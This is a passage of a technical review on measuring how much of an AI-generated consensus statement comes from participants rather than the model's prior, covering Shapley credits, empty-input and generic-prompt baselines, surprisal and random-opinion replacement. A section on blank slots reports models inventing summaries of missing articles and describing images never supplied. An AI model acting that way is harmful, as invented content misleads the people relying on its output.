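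This guarantee holds for every group, but it depends on the model's prior in another way, because the alternatives that a coalition must prefer are counted as a share of what the model tends to write. A 30% minority must prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to block a proposed statement, so it cannot do so if it prefers only a tenth of them, however strongly its members object. Chooi and colleagues recognise that voters must find the source of the alternatives broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model not yet trained as an assistant, since such models seem more politically moderate, or statements written from the perspectives of randomly chosen voters.

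Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that when a system generates statements first and applies a fair vote afterwards, the model has already set the agenda. Their method involves participants' opinions in the writing itself, by prompting a copy of the model with each person's opinion and treating its next-word probabilities as that person's preferences. From these they calculate a lottery over complete statements that no coalition could improve on for its members by using its proportional share of the probability. In a group of five, this guarantees each member an expected score at least a fifth as high as their favourite statement would give them. The guarantee covers only the lottery, and Blair and Larson have no such result for a single statement.

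For single statements, they instead search for the text that best suits the least satisfied participant. They measure fit by perplexity, which rises with a text's average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each token. On three cases from the Habermas Machine's dataset, the worst-off participant's perplexity averaged 2.87 with their best search method, 6.35 with the best of four ordinary drafts, and 15.69 with the original Habermas Machine statements (lower is better). The comparison with the original statements is unfair to the Habermas Machine, because Chinchilla wrote them and the scoring used Llama, the same model that the other two methods used.

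The perplexity score has no baseline either. A sentence that Llama would write for anybody gets a low perplexity under every participant's prompt. In a separate test, Blair and Larson do subtract a baseline. They compare each word's probability when the prompt describes a user who favours stricter gun control with its probability when the opinion field reads "empty". The biggest change comes at the choice between "less" and "more" strict background checks. The same subtraction for a whole statement would show how much each person's opinion had raised its probability.

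Other evidence suggests that proportional weights don't carry over to other systems. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 300 people in the US on each of ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary captured individual opinions, and the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The task was different, since these models were summarising many opinions rather than looking for common ground among five people. The scores for the majority and minority also don't have to sum to one, so a summary that represents everyone badly can score low for both. But a high score can still come from a sentence the summarising model would have written without reading anyone's opinion.

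## Empty inputs: a measured null or a value fixed at zero

Because Naudot and colleagues measure v(∅) by running the model on an empty string, the final score in *llmSHAP* equals the baseline's score plus the sum of the contributors' credits. In *Document Valuation in LLM Summaries*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) instead set v(∅) to zero in advance when dividing the value of a summary of Amazon reviews among the reviews. For each of 48 questions about 24 products, they retrieved the eight most relevant reviews. GPT-4o summarised each of the 255 non-empty subsets (2⁸ − 1) and scored each summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covered the product's key characteristics. They left out the empty subset and call v(∅) = 0 "trivial".

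In one of the paper's examples, about the quality of a game controller, the eight credits range from 0.17 to 1.83 and add up to 9.00. Because v(∅) is set to zero, this total equals the full summary's score, so GPT-4o gets no share of it.

Setting the empty set's value at zero fits poorly with the scoring instructions, which tell GPT-4o to give a 1 to a summary that only notes that the review is irrelevant. An irrelevant review therefore adds 1 when it comes first and, if the other summaries ignore it, nothing when it comes later. Since it comes first in an eighth of the orders, it gets a credit of 0.125 for no information. The lowest credit in the example was 0.17, for a review that praised the quick shipping and mentioned that a grandson had loved the gift. If the empty set had also scored 1, that credit would have been only 0.045.

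What GPT-4o learned about the product in training could matter much more. Ye and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that the model retains such knowledge, but they expect it to rely mainly on the reviews. Suppose GPT-4o could describe this popular controller without any reviews and score 5 (an invented figure). All eight credits would fall by 0.625, their sum would drop from 9 to 4, and three would be negative.

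### When zero is defensible

Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose that platforms share subscription or advertising revenue with the people whose writing AI summaries draw on, in proportion to their credits. For this purpose, it is reasonable to set the value of an empty input at zero. If nobody writes a review, there is no review summary to sell and no revenue to divide, even if GPT-4o could describe the product well without any reviews.

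An organiser dividing a fixed payment among the members of a citizens' jury could make the same argument. A jury without members has no view to report, even if the model could write a plausible one.

Choosing zero still affects who gets the money. If the model could have scored d by itself, setting v(∅) to zero adds d/n to the credit of each of the n contributors, which divides the model's share equally among them. In the controller example, the buyer with the grandson would receive 1.9% of the payment (0.17 out of 9), but if GPT-4o could score 5 without help, a measured baseline would make that review's credit negative. An equal division may well be fair, but the organiser should choose it deliberately and tell the participants.

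Zero is the wrong choice when participants ask how much of the text came from them. The answer depends on what the model would have written without their input, and fixing the value at zero means assuming it would have written nothing.

### What models do with blank slots

Running the aggregator with blank slots avoids that assumption, but the output may not reflect the model's prior. It may instead be a refusal, a request for the opinions, a summary of invented opinions, or the model's own answer to the question.

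Models from 2024 often invented content when the input was missing. In an example from *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025), GPT-4o was asked to summarise an article that was missing from the prompt, and it wrote a summary anyway. The researchers also asked seven models to summarise and compare sets of three articles, with one article removed. A good response would have pointed out the gap and either asked for the article or declined. Only 4% to 11% of responses, depending on the model, met the researchers' full standard. Some models made up the missing article without comment, while others labelled their version hypothetical. In a different task, models sometimes replaced an unanswerable question with one they could answer.

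Later models had the same problem when the missing input was an image. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about pictures it had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

Other recent results are much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested the model on 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and that it avoided inventing anything in 93.8% of them. An aggregator's template with blank opinion slots is a prompt of this kind, so replacing an older model with a newer one could change the baseline from a statement full of invented opinions to a request for the real ones.

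A single sentence in the instructions can have the same effect. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two models answered questions using reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so on 90%. Adding a sentence that told the models to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Without that sentence, Claude's rate varied by topic, from 40% on family rights to 97% on job automation.

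### How a refusal hides the prior

Organisers have good reason to include such a sentence, because they don't want a group's statement to contain views that nobody expressed. But it also makes a refusal more likely when all the slots are blank. In the invented example with A, B and C, where the final statement makes ten claims, the possible responses could lead to these credits:

| Response to blank slots | Claims shared with the final statement | Baseline share | A | B | C |
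|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses or asks for the opinions | 0 | 0% | 4.33 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Invents opinions and summarises them | 3 | 30% | 3.33 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Answers the question itself | 4 | 40% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The model could have the same prior in all three rows. In the first row, that prior doesn't appear in the output until someone submits an opinion, so the first contributor gets the credit for it.

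Suppose that a fourth participant, D, writes only "I have no strong view". This fills a slot, so the aggregator stops asking for opinions and writes its default statement, which makes four of the ten claims. If other opinions are already present, adding D's changes nothing. D arrives first in a quarter of the orders, so under the refusal baseline D gets credit for one claim, and A, B and C get 4, 2.5 and 2.5. If the baseline scores 4 instead, D gets nothing, and the others get 3, 1.5 and 1.5.

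The instruction to stay within the opinions may also reduce the model's real share, since it still applies when there are opinions to summarise. We can't tell from a refusal by how much, because a model that writes nothing without opinions may add a great deal when given one short opinion.

Embedding scores have a different problem. A refusal that mentions house prices makes no claims about housing policy, but its cosine similarity to the final statement will probably be above zero because both are about housing. The baseline share would then reflect the shared topic and again reveal little about the prior.

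Researchers can avoid generating a baseline text. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output to passages in its prompt. It describes scoring a subset of passages by the probability that the model produces that exact output from the instruction and those passages. For the empty coalition, the score is the output's probability given the instruction alone.

A tendency to refuse still lowers the probability of the final statement, but only by a limited amount. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the probability is a hundredth of what it would be if the model never refused. This adds 4.6 to the statement's surprisal, because −ln(0.01) = 4.6. If the surprisal is 60 with all the opinions and 150 with none, refusal accounts for only about 5 points of the 90-point difference.

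This works only on the logarithmic scale. The raw probability of an exact paragraph is almost always close to zero without the opinions, so the baseline share would look like zero again. The method also requires a model whose probabilities the researcher can read.

### Content-free inputs

Researchers also use empty inputs to measure and correct a model's bias. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 one positive and one negative film review, each with its label, and then had it classify the string "N/A" in place of a third review. Because "N/A" is a "content-free" input, an unbiased model should have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

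To correct the bias, they divided each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. For instance, a real review that GPT-3 rated 60% positive would get 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so its label would change to negative. Across a range of tasks, the correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison, as in *RBCorr* (2026).

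Later work showed that inputs meant to be content-free still carry some content. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the overall performance of GPT-J, an open model, which suggests that "N/A" itself favours certain labels. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure in a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both the question and sentence slots, the model leaned towards answering yes, probably because the two texts matched. An aggregator could similarly mistake five slots containing "N/A" for five people in agreement.

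Zhao and colleagues had two advantages that are missing when the output is a collective statement. They knew that an unbiased answer to an empty input would be an even split between two labels, whereas nobody can specify an unbiased paragraph about house prices. They also compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so GPT-3 could not refuse.

Their method of averaging results over three empty inputs is still useful, because any single one is imperfect. They used "N/A", the empty string and a token that marks a masked word. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) extends this to a varied set of meaningless symbols, words and sentences written by GPT-4, so that no single odd example dominates.

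### Fresh draws and stored outputs

Even with the same empty input, a model can refuse on one run and answer on the next. Naudot and colleagues show that this randomness can break the rule that credits sum to v(N) − v(∅). If the program reruns the model each time it needs a score, the value it adds for a coalition can differ from the value it subtracts, so they no longer cancel.

The baseline score enters the calculation once for each participant, with a weight of 1/n. Suppose a program reruns the baseline for each of A, B and C, while all other scores stay the same. The model answers the question in A's and C's runs, which gives a baseline score of 4, but refuses in B's, which gives a score of 0. A then gets 3, B gets 2.83 and C gets 1.5. These credits sum to 7.33, but the total should be 6 with a baseline of 4, or 10 with a baseline of 0. B also gets almost twice as much credit as C, although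 their opinions have the same effect on every coalition.

Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing the output for each coalition and reusing it throughout the calculation. B and C then get equal credit, and the sum is correct. But the baseline share is now either 0% or 40%, depending on what the model wrote on a single run. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored outputs can make a model seem "less stochastic" than it is in real use.

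Setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word, doesn't help much either. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that GPT-4o's summaries still varied slightly at that setting. And even if a model refused in exactly the same way every time, we would learn nothing about the prior from the refusal.

The baseline is therefore better understood as a distribution of texts, with each run drawing one. Researchers can run the empty input many times, score every output, and store the average as v(∅) for all participants. The credits then sum correctly, because every calculation uses the same number, and they no longer depend on a single run. It's important to average the scores rather than choose one typical text, which may be a refusal.

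Suppose 20 runs produce 12 refusals or requests for opinions, which score 0 each; three statements based on invented opinions, which score 3 each; and five direct answers, which score 4 each. The average is (0 + 9 + 20)/20 = 1.45, a baseline share of 14.5%. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval for the average is roughly 0.6 to 2.3, and this alone makes each credit uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction.

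No single run scored 1.45, so researchers should also report how often each type of response occurred. Without the refusals, the average is 29/8 = 3.6, or a share of 36%. The 14.5% share measures what this aggregator does when nobody contributes. The 36% share is closer to a measure of the prior, although it includes the invented opinions and depends on the runs without refusals being representative.

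It's usually better to generate more texts than to score the same text repeatedly. Ye and Yoganarasimhan measured how much their scores varied and attributed about 53% of the variance to differences between summaries and 47% to inconsistent scoring. If there are m texts and each is scored k times, the variance of the average is

σ²(text)/m + σ²(scoring)/(m · k)

They estimated a variance of 0.130 from the text and 0.115 from the scoring. To save money, they wrote one summary per subset and scored it four times, which gives the average score a variance of 0.159. Scoring four summaries once each would reduce that to 0.061. Writing four summaries for every subset would be expensive, but the baseline is only one subset, and its score affects everyone's credit.

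The same runs can also provide a baseline for each claim. If an eligibility rule from the final statement appears in 8 of the 20 baseline texts, its baseline score is 0.4, and the participants share the remaining 0.6. If a deadline appears in none of the texts, the participants share full credit for it. However, 12 of the 20 runs were refusals, so only eight texts could have included a deadline.

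## A generic prompt: separating the question's share from the participants'

Asking the model the question directly avoids the refusals and invented opinions that blank slots can produce. It also includes the question in the baseline, so participants get no credit for what the model would have written from the question alone.

### A baseline with no prompt

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, set out to measure how much of an AI-assisted text comes from the person who prompted the model. They compare the surprisal of the output y with and without the human input x:

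φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Here I(y) is the surprisal of the text when the model has no prompt, and I(y | x) is its surprisal when the model has the input. The human contribution, φ, is the fraction by which the input reduces the surprisal.

To test the measure, they had models write news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents from progressively less informative inputs: a full draft to polish, a summary, a title, and a subject of a few words (not used for poems). Scores generally fell as the input became less informative. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, repeated the test on 30 news items with a small Llama model. The average score was 85% for a full draft, 71% for a summary, 54% for a title and 49% for a subject.

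The last figure is surprisingly high, since the subjects in the news data average only four words. In Amin's version, "no prompt" means that the model's only input is a start-of-text marker, so nothing indicates that the text will be a news article, let alone one about a particular subject. A request to generate a news article on that subject, with a word limit and a fixed opening word, removes much of this uncertainty, and φ counts the entire reduction as the person's contribution. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) uses the same marker as its baseline when measuring how well a story so far predicts each new turn.

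Xie and colleagues also checked their measure against human judgement. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of texts, each with its prompt, and chose the text with the higher human contribution. Their majority verdict matched the measure's ranking in 95.9% of the pairs. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because it included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Most of the disagreements were in pairs with a gap below 0.2, and two participants in a deliberation could easily score closer together than that. The annotators were also told to judge how much of the output's total information came from the human input, so their agreement shows that people can apply this definition but is weaker evidence that they would have chosen it.

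In real conversations with ChatGPT, requests for editing generally scored higher than requests for creative writing. Xie and colleagues give an editing example that scored 92.9% and a creative writing example that scored 16.1%. An aggregator's work can resemble either. When the fine-tuned Chinchilla copied one participant's opinion on house prices almost word for word, its work was close to editing. A model that turns five one-line opinions into a full page is doing something closer to creative writing.

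The score also depends on settings that contributors don't control. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.9, scores generally fell, because the model chose less likely words, which could not be predicted from the input. Scores also fell when the researchers requested longer texts from the same titles. An organiser could therefore lower the participants' measured share by raising the temperature or the word limit, even if their opinions stayed the same.

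### Dividing the surprisal of a group statement

Suppose that an aggregator writes a statement with these surprisals, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The numbers are invented.

| What the model has been given | Surprisal of the statement | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | |
| The question and instructions | 180 | 120 |
| The question, instructions and opinions | 60 | 120 |

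If we treat the whole prompt as human input and use no prompt as the baseline, φ is (300 − 60)/300, or 80%. If the baseline includes the question and instructions, the opinions account for (180 − 60)/180, or 67%, of what remains. Of the original 300, the question and instructions account for 40%, the opinions for another 40%, and 20% remains unexplained.

An organiser who tells participants that 80% of the statement was "human" would be crediting them with the organiser's own work. Participants usually don't write the question. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the researchers wrote all ten questions, and the participants only answered them. Blair and Larson point out that free-text answers can reduce organisers' power over the agenda, because people don't have to choose from a preset list. But the organiser still chooses the question, and if the baseline has no prompt,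 that influence is credited to the participants.

The error also changes participants' relative credit. If only v(∅) omits the question, the Shapley formula splits the question's 120 nats equally among the participants, as it does with any change to v(∅) alone. Credits of 60, 40 and 20 nats for A, B and C would become 100, 80 and 60. C's credit would rise from a third of A's to three-fifths, although neither of them wrote the question.

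Amin and colleagues make a similar criticism of likelihood scores in general. A prompt can contain templates, system instructions and retrieved passages, and the score counts all of them as the person's contribution unless someone separates them out. In one of their tests, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when it had only part of it.

The split also depends on whether the question or the opinions are added first. The opinions mention housing and subsidies too, so they would reveal much of the topic without the question. Suppose the statement's surprisal were 90 with the opinions alone. Adding the opinions first would then give them 210 and leave 30 for the question. A Shapley calculation that treated the question as another contributor would average the two orders, giving 165 to the opinions and 75 to the question. For most deliberations,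 putting the question first is more reasonable because the participants wrote their opinions in response to it.

Even then, the question's 40% combines the organiser's choice of topic with the model's prior on that topic. A six-word question about house prices lowers the statement's surprisal from 300 to 180 partly because the model has learned which arguments usually follow such a question. The unexplained 20% measures how much the model's wording could still vary given its full input, which is different from the model's share. It would shrink at a lower temperature even if the model added just as many arguments of its own.

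### Why surprisal and claim counts disagree

In the earlier example with A, B and C, the generic-prompt baseline made four of the final statement's ten claims, which gave it a baseline share of 40%. Now suppose that each claim takes one sentence and that the 300 nats are distributed like this:

| What the model has been given | Four generic sentences | Six specific sentences | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|---|
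| Nothing | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| The question and instructions | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| The opinions too | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The generic sentences might be "Housing should be affordable" and "Policy should be fair." The model can easily predict them from the question, and adding the opinions doesn't make them easier to predict. They make up 40% of the claims but only 20/180, or 11%, of the surprisal that remains after conditioning on the question.

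Amin and colleagues prove that a score of this kind is a weighted average of the scores of a text's parts, where each part's weight is its share of the surprisal. Here the generic sentences score 0 with a weight of 11%, and the specific sentences score (160 − 40)/160 = 75% with a weight of 89%, which gives the opinions 67%. Counting claims instead gives the participants 60%.

The gap widens as the statement becomes more generic. If the aggregator adds four more sentences of the same kind, the baseline text matches 8 of the 14 claims. The participants' share then falls from 60% to 43% by claim count, but only from 67% to 60% by surprisal. The claim count would support a participant's complaint that the statement is mostly platitudes, while the surprisal measure would hardly reflect the problem.

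Surprisal has the opposite fault with rare strings, giving them too much credit. Amin and colleagues asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random details, such as the code PX-7A9-A11. With the small Llama model, adding the details raised the average score from 55% to 75%, higher than the 71% for prompts that summarised an article's key ideas. The codes are almost impossible to predict without the prompt and easy to copy with it, so the prompt gets a lot of credit for them even though they add nothing to the article. Including the question in the baseline wouldn't solve this, because the question doesn't predict the codes either.

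In a deliberation, a participant who mentions an exact sum or an obscure street name could gain credit in the same way if the statement repeats that detail. The effect is probably small for ordinary vocabulary. When Amin and colleagues only required two particular words, the score rose by about three percentage points, whether the words were rare or common.

A more serious problem is that surprisal can undervalue a change of position. Suppose the model supports subsidies 80% of the time and opposes them 20% of the time when given only the question, and the opinions lead it to oppose them. The surprisal of that choice is −ln(0.2) = 1.6 nats, less than 1% of the 180. Once the statement has taken a side, the usual arguments for that side become easier to predict, so the opinions get little credit for those as well. Yet a comparison of claims could find that nearly everything had changed. Most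 participants would care more about reversing the group's position than about getting a street name into the text, so a report on influence should give the stance separately.

### Measuring the prior against the context

Researchers studying how models use information in their prompts often already include the question in the baseline. An early example is *Surface Form Competition* (2021), on choosing among possible answers. A model may give an answer high probability just because its wording is common. The paper therefore divides the answer's probability given the full prompt by its probability given a short string from the same domain, usually the end of the prompt. For "The bar closed because", this could be the word "because". The baseline then includes the expectation that some cause will follow, and the ratio isolates the effect of the bar closing.

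Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, apply the same idea to questions. Their persuasion score measures how much a context c changes a model's answers a to a question q:

ψ = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The logarithm is how much an answer's surprisal drops when the model also has the context. If the context is the set of opinions and the answer is the group statement, that drop is the 120 nats between the second and third rows of the table. The sum averages the drop over all the statements the model might write from those opinions. ψ is therefore a better measure of an aggregator's general dependence on opinions than the surprisal of a single statement, but it is harder to calculate for long texts. Du and colleagues avoided that problem by using only the first token of each answer.

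In experiments, models were generally less easily swayed by context about entities that appeared more often in their training data. For example, a model has already learned a lot about Harry Potter and Voldemort, so a new claim about them in its context is less likely to change its answer. If the same applies to policy, participants' opinions might influence a statement about a local bus route more than one about a national controversy. This is speculative, because the experiments used short factual questions and older models.

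A high persuasion score also doesn't show that the output moved towards what the context recommended. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the context shifts the model's answers towards a chosen target. With a participant's own position as the target, this measure could distinguish an opinion that moved the statement towards that position from one that moved it away.

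The evidence on how much models rely on their priors is mixed. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warns that models often ignore a context that conflicts with what they learned in training. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) tested this by giving models passages that contradicted known facts, and found each model's prior by asking the same question without the passage. On two sets of 400 examples, Qwen3-8B gave the passage's answer a higher probability than its prior answer in 88% and 98% of cases. But following a passage on a single fact is much simpler than writing a statement.

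*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* studies a setting closer to deliberation. Pairs of AI agents argued about twelve topics for five rounds, and the researchers modelled each change of opinion as a combination of several influences, including the other agent's opinion and the model's default stance. In all six models, the default stance alone explained more of the changes than any other single influence. For the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the other agent's influence tended to be at least as strong as the default stance's, but this was partly because these models' opinions barely changed. The result is therefore not enough to conclude that better models have weaker default stances.

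*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead reduces what the model knows by training it on anonymised text. On a test of factual recall, a three-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 3.8% of questions correctly, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary model of the same size. An aggregator of this kind would have fewer facts of its own to add, but it could still have a default stance on housing subsidies, since anonymised text can still include people's arguments about them.

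Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, but Xie and colleagues found that an open model could do the scoring instead and still rank full drafts above summaries, and summaries above titles. If an open model scored group statements, though, the surprisal given the question would reflect that model's default views, which may differ from the aggregator's on the questions that divide people.

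### What the generic prompt should keep

A sensible rule is to keep everything the organiser would have given the aggregator no matter who took part, and to remove only what came from the participants.

The question should stay exactly as the participants saw it, because wording alone can have a large effect on the answers. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a group decision. The second option received 4.3% of the responses in one version and 68.8% in the other. If the baseline used a neutral paraphrase of a loaded question, the effect of the loaded wording would be attributed to the participants. Keeping the original wording includes that effect in the baseline but doesn't separate it from the rest of the baseline. An organiser who wants to show the effect can run the generic prompt with several phrasings,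 including a negated one, and report how much the output changes.

The wording of the instructions seems to matter less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models 92 political survey questions with and without an instruction to pretend to be a voter. The two sets of answers agreed fairly well, at about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Asking models to answer "as an LLM" was more disruptive, and several models refused to take a position. A generic prompt should therefore ask for a statement on the question rather than the model's own opinion.

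The prompt should also keep the length limit. Without one, a model might produce an essay with forty claims, and some would match the final statement just because there were so many. This would raise the baseline share for a reason unrelated to the participants or the model's views. Surprisal is less sensitive to this problem because it scores the final statement and doesn't need a separate baseline text.

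It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include the request for consensus. Without it, the model may argue for one side, and the participants get credit for all the hedging and compromise in the final statement, even if the instructions produced them. With it, the model may write a balanced text by default, and a group that reached a compromise gets little credit for it. Running both versions shows how much of the hedging and compromise comes from the instruction. The request can ask for a statement that people with different views could accept, but it should not mention "the opinions below", which would bring back the problems of blank slots.

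Some instructions make no sense without participants' opinions. The prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) requests a single consensus view in continuous prose under fixed headings, and a generic prompt could keep all of these requirements. But the original prompt also instructs the model to count the opinions on each side and compare the counts with half the total. With no opinions, every count is zero and neither side has more than half, so the consensus is classed as "ambiguous". A baseline that kept this rule would therefore be non-committal on every question, whatever the model's prior.

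Even a very short generic prompt isn't neutral. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) compared several no-context references for a method that reduces repetitive text. Replacing the start marker with "Answer:" raised accuracy on maths problems from 74.2% to 77.2% but made open-ended writing worse. No reference was best on every measure.

A fact in the final statement may come from background material rather than from a participant. The Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, as *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes, but real assemblies typically do. If the organiser gives the aggregator a briefing along with the opinions, the baseline should include it. Suppose this lowers the baseline surprisal in the example from 180 to 140 nats, while the final figure stays at 60. The opinions' share of the baseline then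 falls from 67% to 57%, and the 40 nats removed from the baseline are credited to the briefing.

When only the participants read the briefing, its facts can reach the statement only through their opinions. Leaving the briefing out of the baseline gives participants credit for passing on the experts' information, while including it removes their credit for deciding which facts mattered. The organiser can calculate the share both ways and tell participants how much of their credit depends on the briefing.

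## Random opinions in place of absent participants

Unlike a generic prompt, a random-opinion baseline keeps the aggregator's instructions the same for every coalition. The researcher always runs the aggregator's usual prompt, filling each absent participant's slot with a stranger's opinion. For the empty coalition, all the opinions come from strangers. Because no slot is blank, the model is unlikely to refuse or ask for the missing opinions. Any one stranger might happen to agree with A or with B, so the researcher repeats this with many draws from a pool of opinions and averages the scores.

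### From missing features to missing opinions

The method comes from research on models that make predictions from a fixed list of features, such as a person's age and income. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several ways to score a set S of features while the others are missing. The simplest is the fixed baseline described earlier, v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}), with a single reference input x′. A random baseline draws x′ from a distribution D and averages the results, which the symbol E denotes:

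v(S) = E_{x′∼D} [ f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}) ]

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that the credits from a random baseline are the average of the credits from the fixed baselines it is drawn from. A random baseline therefore averages many comparisons, each with a particular reference input, so randomness doesn't make it neutral.

Both formulas ignore the features that are present when choosing replacements for the missing ones. A conditional baseline instead draws replacements that fit them:

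v(S) = E_{x′∼D} [ f(x′) | x′_S = x_S ]

The average now covers only inputs that match the real one on every feature in S. If an adult's weight is present but their height is missing, independent draws could pair that weight with a toddler's height, while conditional draws would use only the heights of people with the same weight.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) compares the two methods on a model that adds two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match in the data. The average output is 1, so v(∅) is 1 with either method.

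Suppose both numbers are 1, which gives an output of 2. With independent draws, the average output when only x₁ is known is 1.5, because the replacement for x₂ is 1 half the time. Each number then adds 0.5 whether it is added first or second. With conditional draws, x₁ = 1 guarantees that x₂ = 1, so the average output is already 2 when only one number is known. The first number added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. Each number still gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders, but its leave-one-out effect is 0.5 with independent draws and 0 with conditional ones.

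The credits themselves differ if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, a combination that never occurs in the data:

| Draws | v(∅) | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Lu gives the conditional credits as 1.5 and −0.5. These can't be right, because they sum to 1 and should sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is 0. The calculation leaves out v(∅), and this omission raises both credits by half a point.

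Lu concludes that conditional draws can mislead, and an example from Sundararajan and Najmi supports this without the error. Their model returns the square of y, whatever x is. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. In that case, knowing x is enough to determine y, so x and y each get a credit of 11.25 even though the model never uses x.

In a deliberation, conditional draws would replace C with someone whose opinion tends to go with A's and B's. A participant whose opinion had no effect on the aggregator could then get credit, because their presence changes which replacements the researcher draws. Free text adds another problem because people rarely write identical opinions. If the researcher requires an exact match, the only group that matches A's opinion is A's own, so whoever is added first brings the score to v(N). Everyone then gets equal credit,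 regardless of what they wrote. A second model could generate opinions that plausibly go with A's, but the credits would depend on that model's predictions.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends independent draws for explaining a model, and conditional draws for explaining the wider system around it when impossible combinations could cause problems. Independent draws are better here because participants want to know what the aggregator did with their opinions. Independent draws also rarely produce an impossible combination, since people who disagree often end up in the same group.

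In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to these choices. They showed eight versions of Shapley credits to 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. They agree with Chen and colleagues that data in tables rarely has a neutral baseline. Participants rated the version that drew each missing value separately as the clearest, and a fixed baseline of zero as the most confusing. Conditional draws raised the odds of greater confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, but no version reliably improved accuracy. They caution that results may differ for language. Still, an organiser shouldn't assume that a breakdown of credit is sound just because participants find it convincing.

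### A, B and C among strangers

In the invented example, the final statement makes ten claims. Suppose that replacing absent participants with random opinions gives the average scores in the last column, which are also invented:

| Participants present | Score with the others omitted | Score with the others replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (generic prompt) | 5 |
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
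| A and B | 8 | 7 |
| A and C | 8 | 10 |
| B and C | 6 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 |

Filling an absent participant's slot with a stranger's opinion can raise or lower the score. With A and B present, a stranger in C's slot lowers it from 8 to 7, because the stranger's opinion pulls the statement away from the final one. With A and C present, a stranger in B's slot raises it from 8 to 10, because the stranger makes the same point as B.

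The Shapley formula weights the four situations in which each person can arrive by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, as before:

- A gets 2/3 + 2/6 + 4/6 + 4/3 = 3.
- B gets 0/3 + 0/6 + 0/6 + 0/3 = 0.
- C gets 1/3 + 3/6 + 1/6 + 3/3 = 2.

B and C each scored 1.5 claims when the researcher omitted absent opinions. When strangers' opinions replace the absent ones, B scores 0, because the strangers supply B's view whether or not B takes part. C rises to 2 claims, because strangers' opinions are a worse substitute for C's opinion than no opinion at all. A still scores 3, but A's share of the participants' total rises from half (3 of 6) to 60% (3 of 5).

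The leave-one-out effects also change, from 4, 2 and 2 to 4, 0 and 3, because "without B" now means "with someone else in B's place".

### Separating the prior from the pool

The baseline share is now 50%, but it doesn't measure only the model's prior. Some of the five claims may come from the model's habits, and others may appear because many people in the pool make them. Strangers' opinions can also displace claims that the model would otherwise have made, so the generic-prompt baseline's score of 4 doesn't mean that four of the five claims come from the prior and one from the pool.

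Comparing the baselines claim by claim shows whether this has happened. The scores of 4 and 5 could arise like this:

| Kind of claim in the final statement | Number | In generic-prompt statements | In random-opinion statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 3 | Always | Always |
| A call for further review | 1 | Always | Never |
| Points that strangers often make, including B's | 2 | Never | Always |
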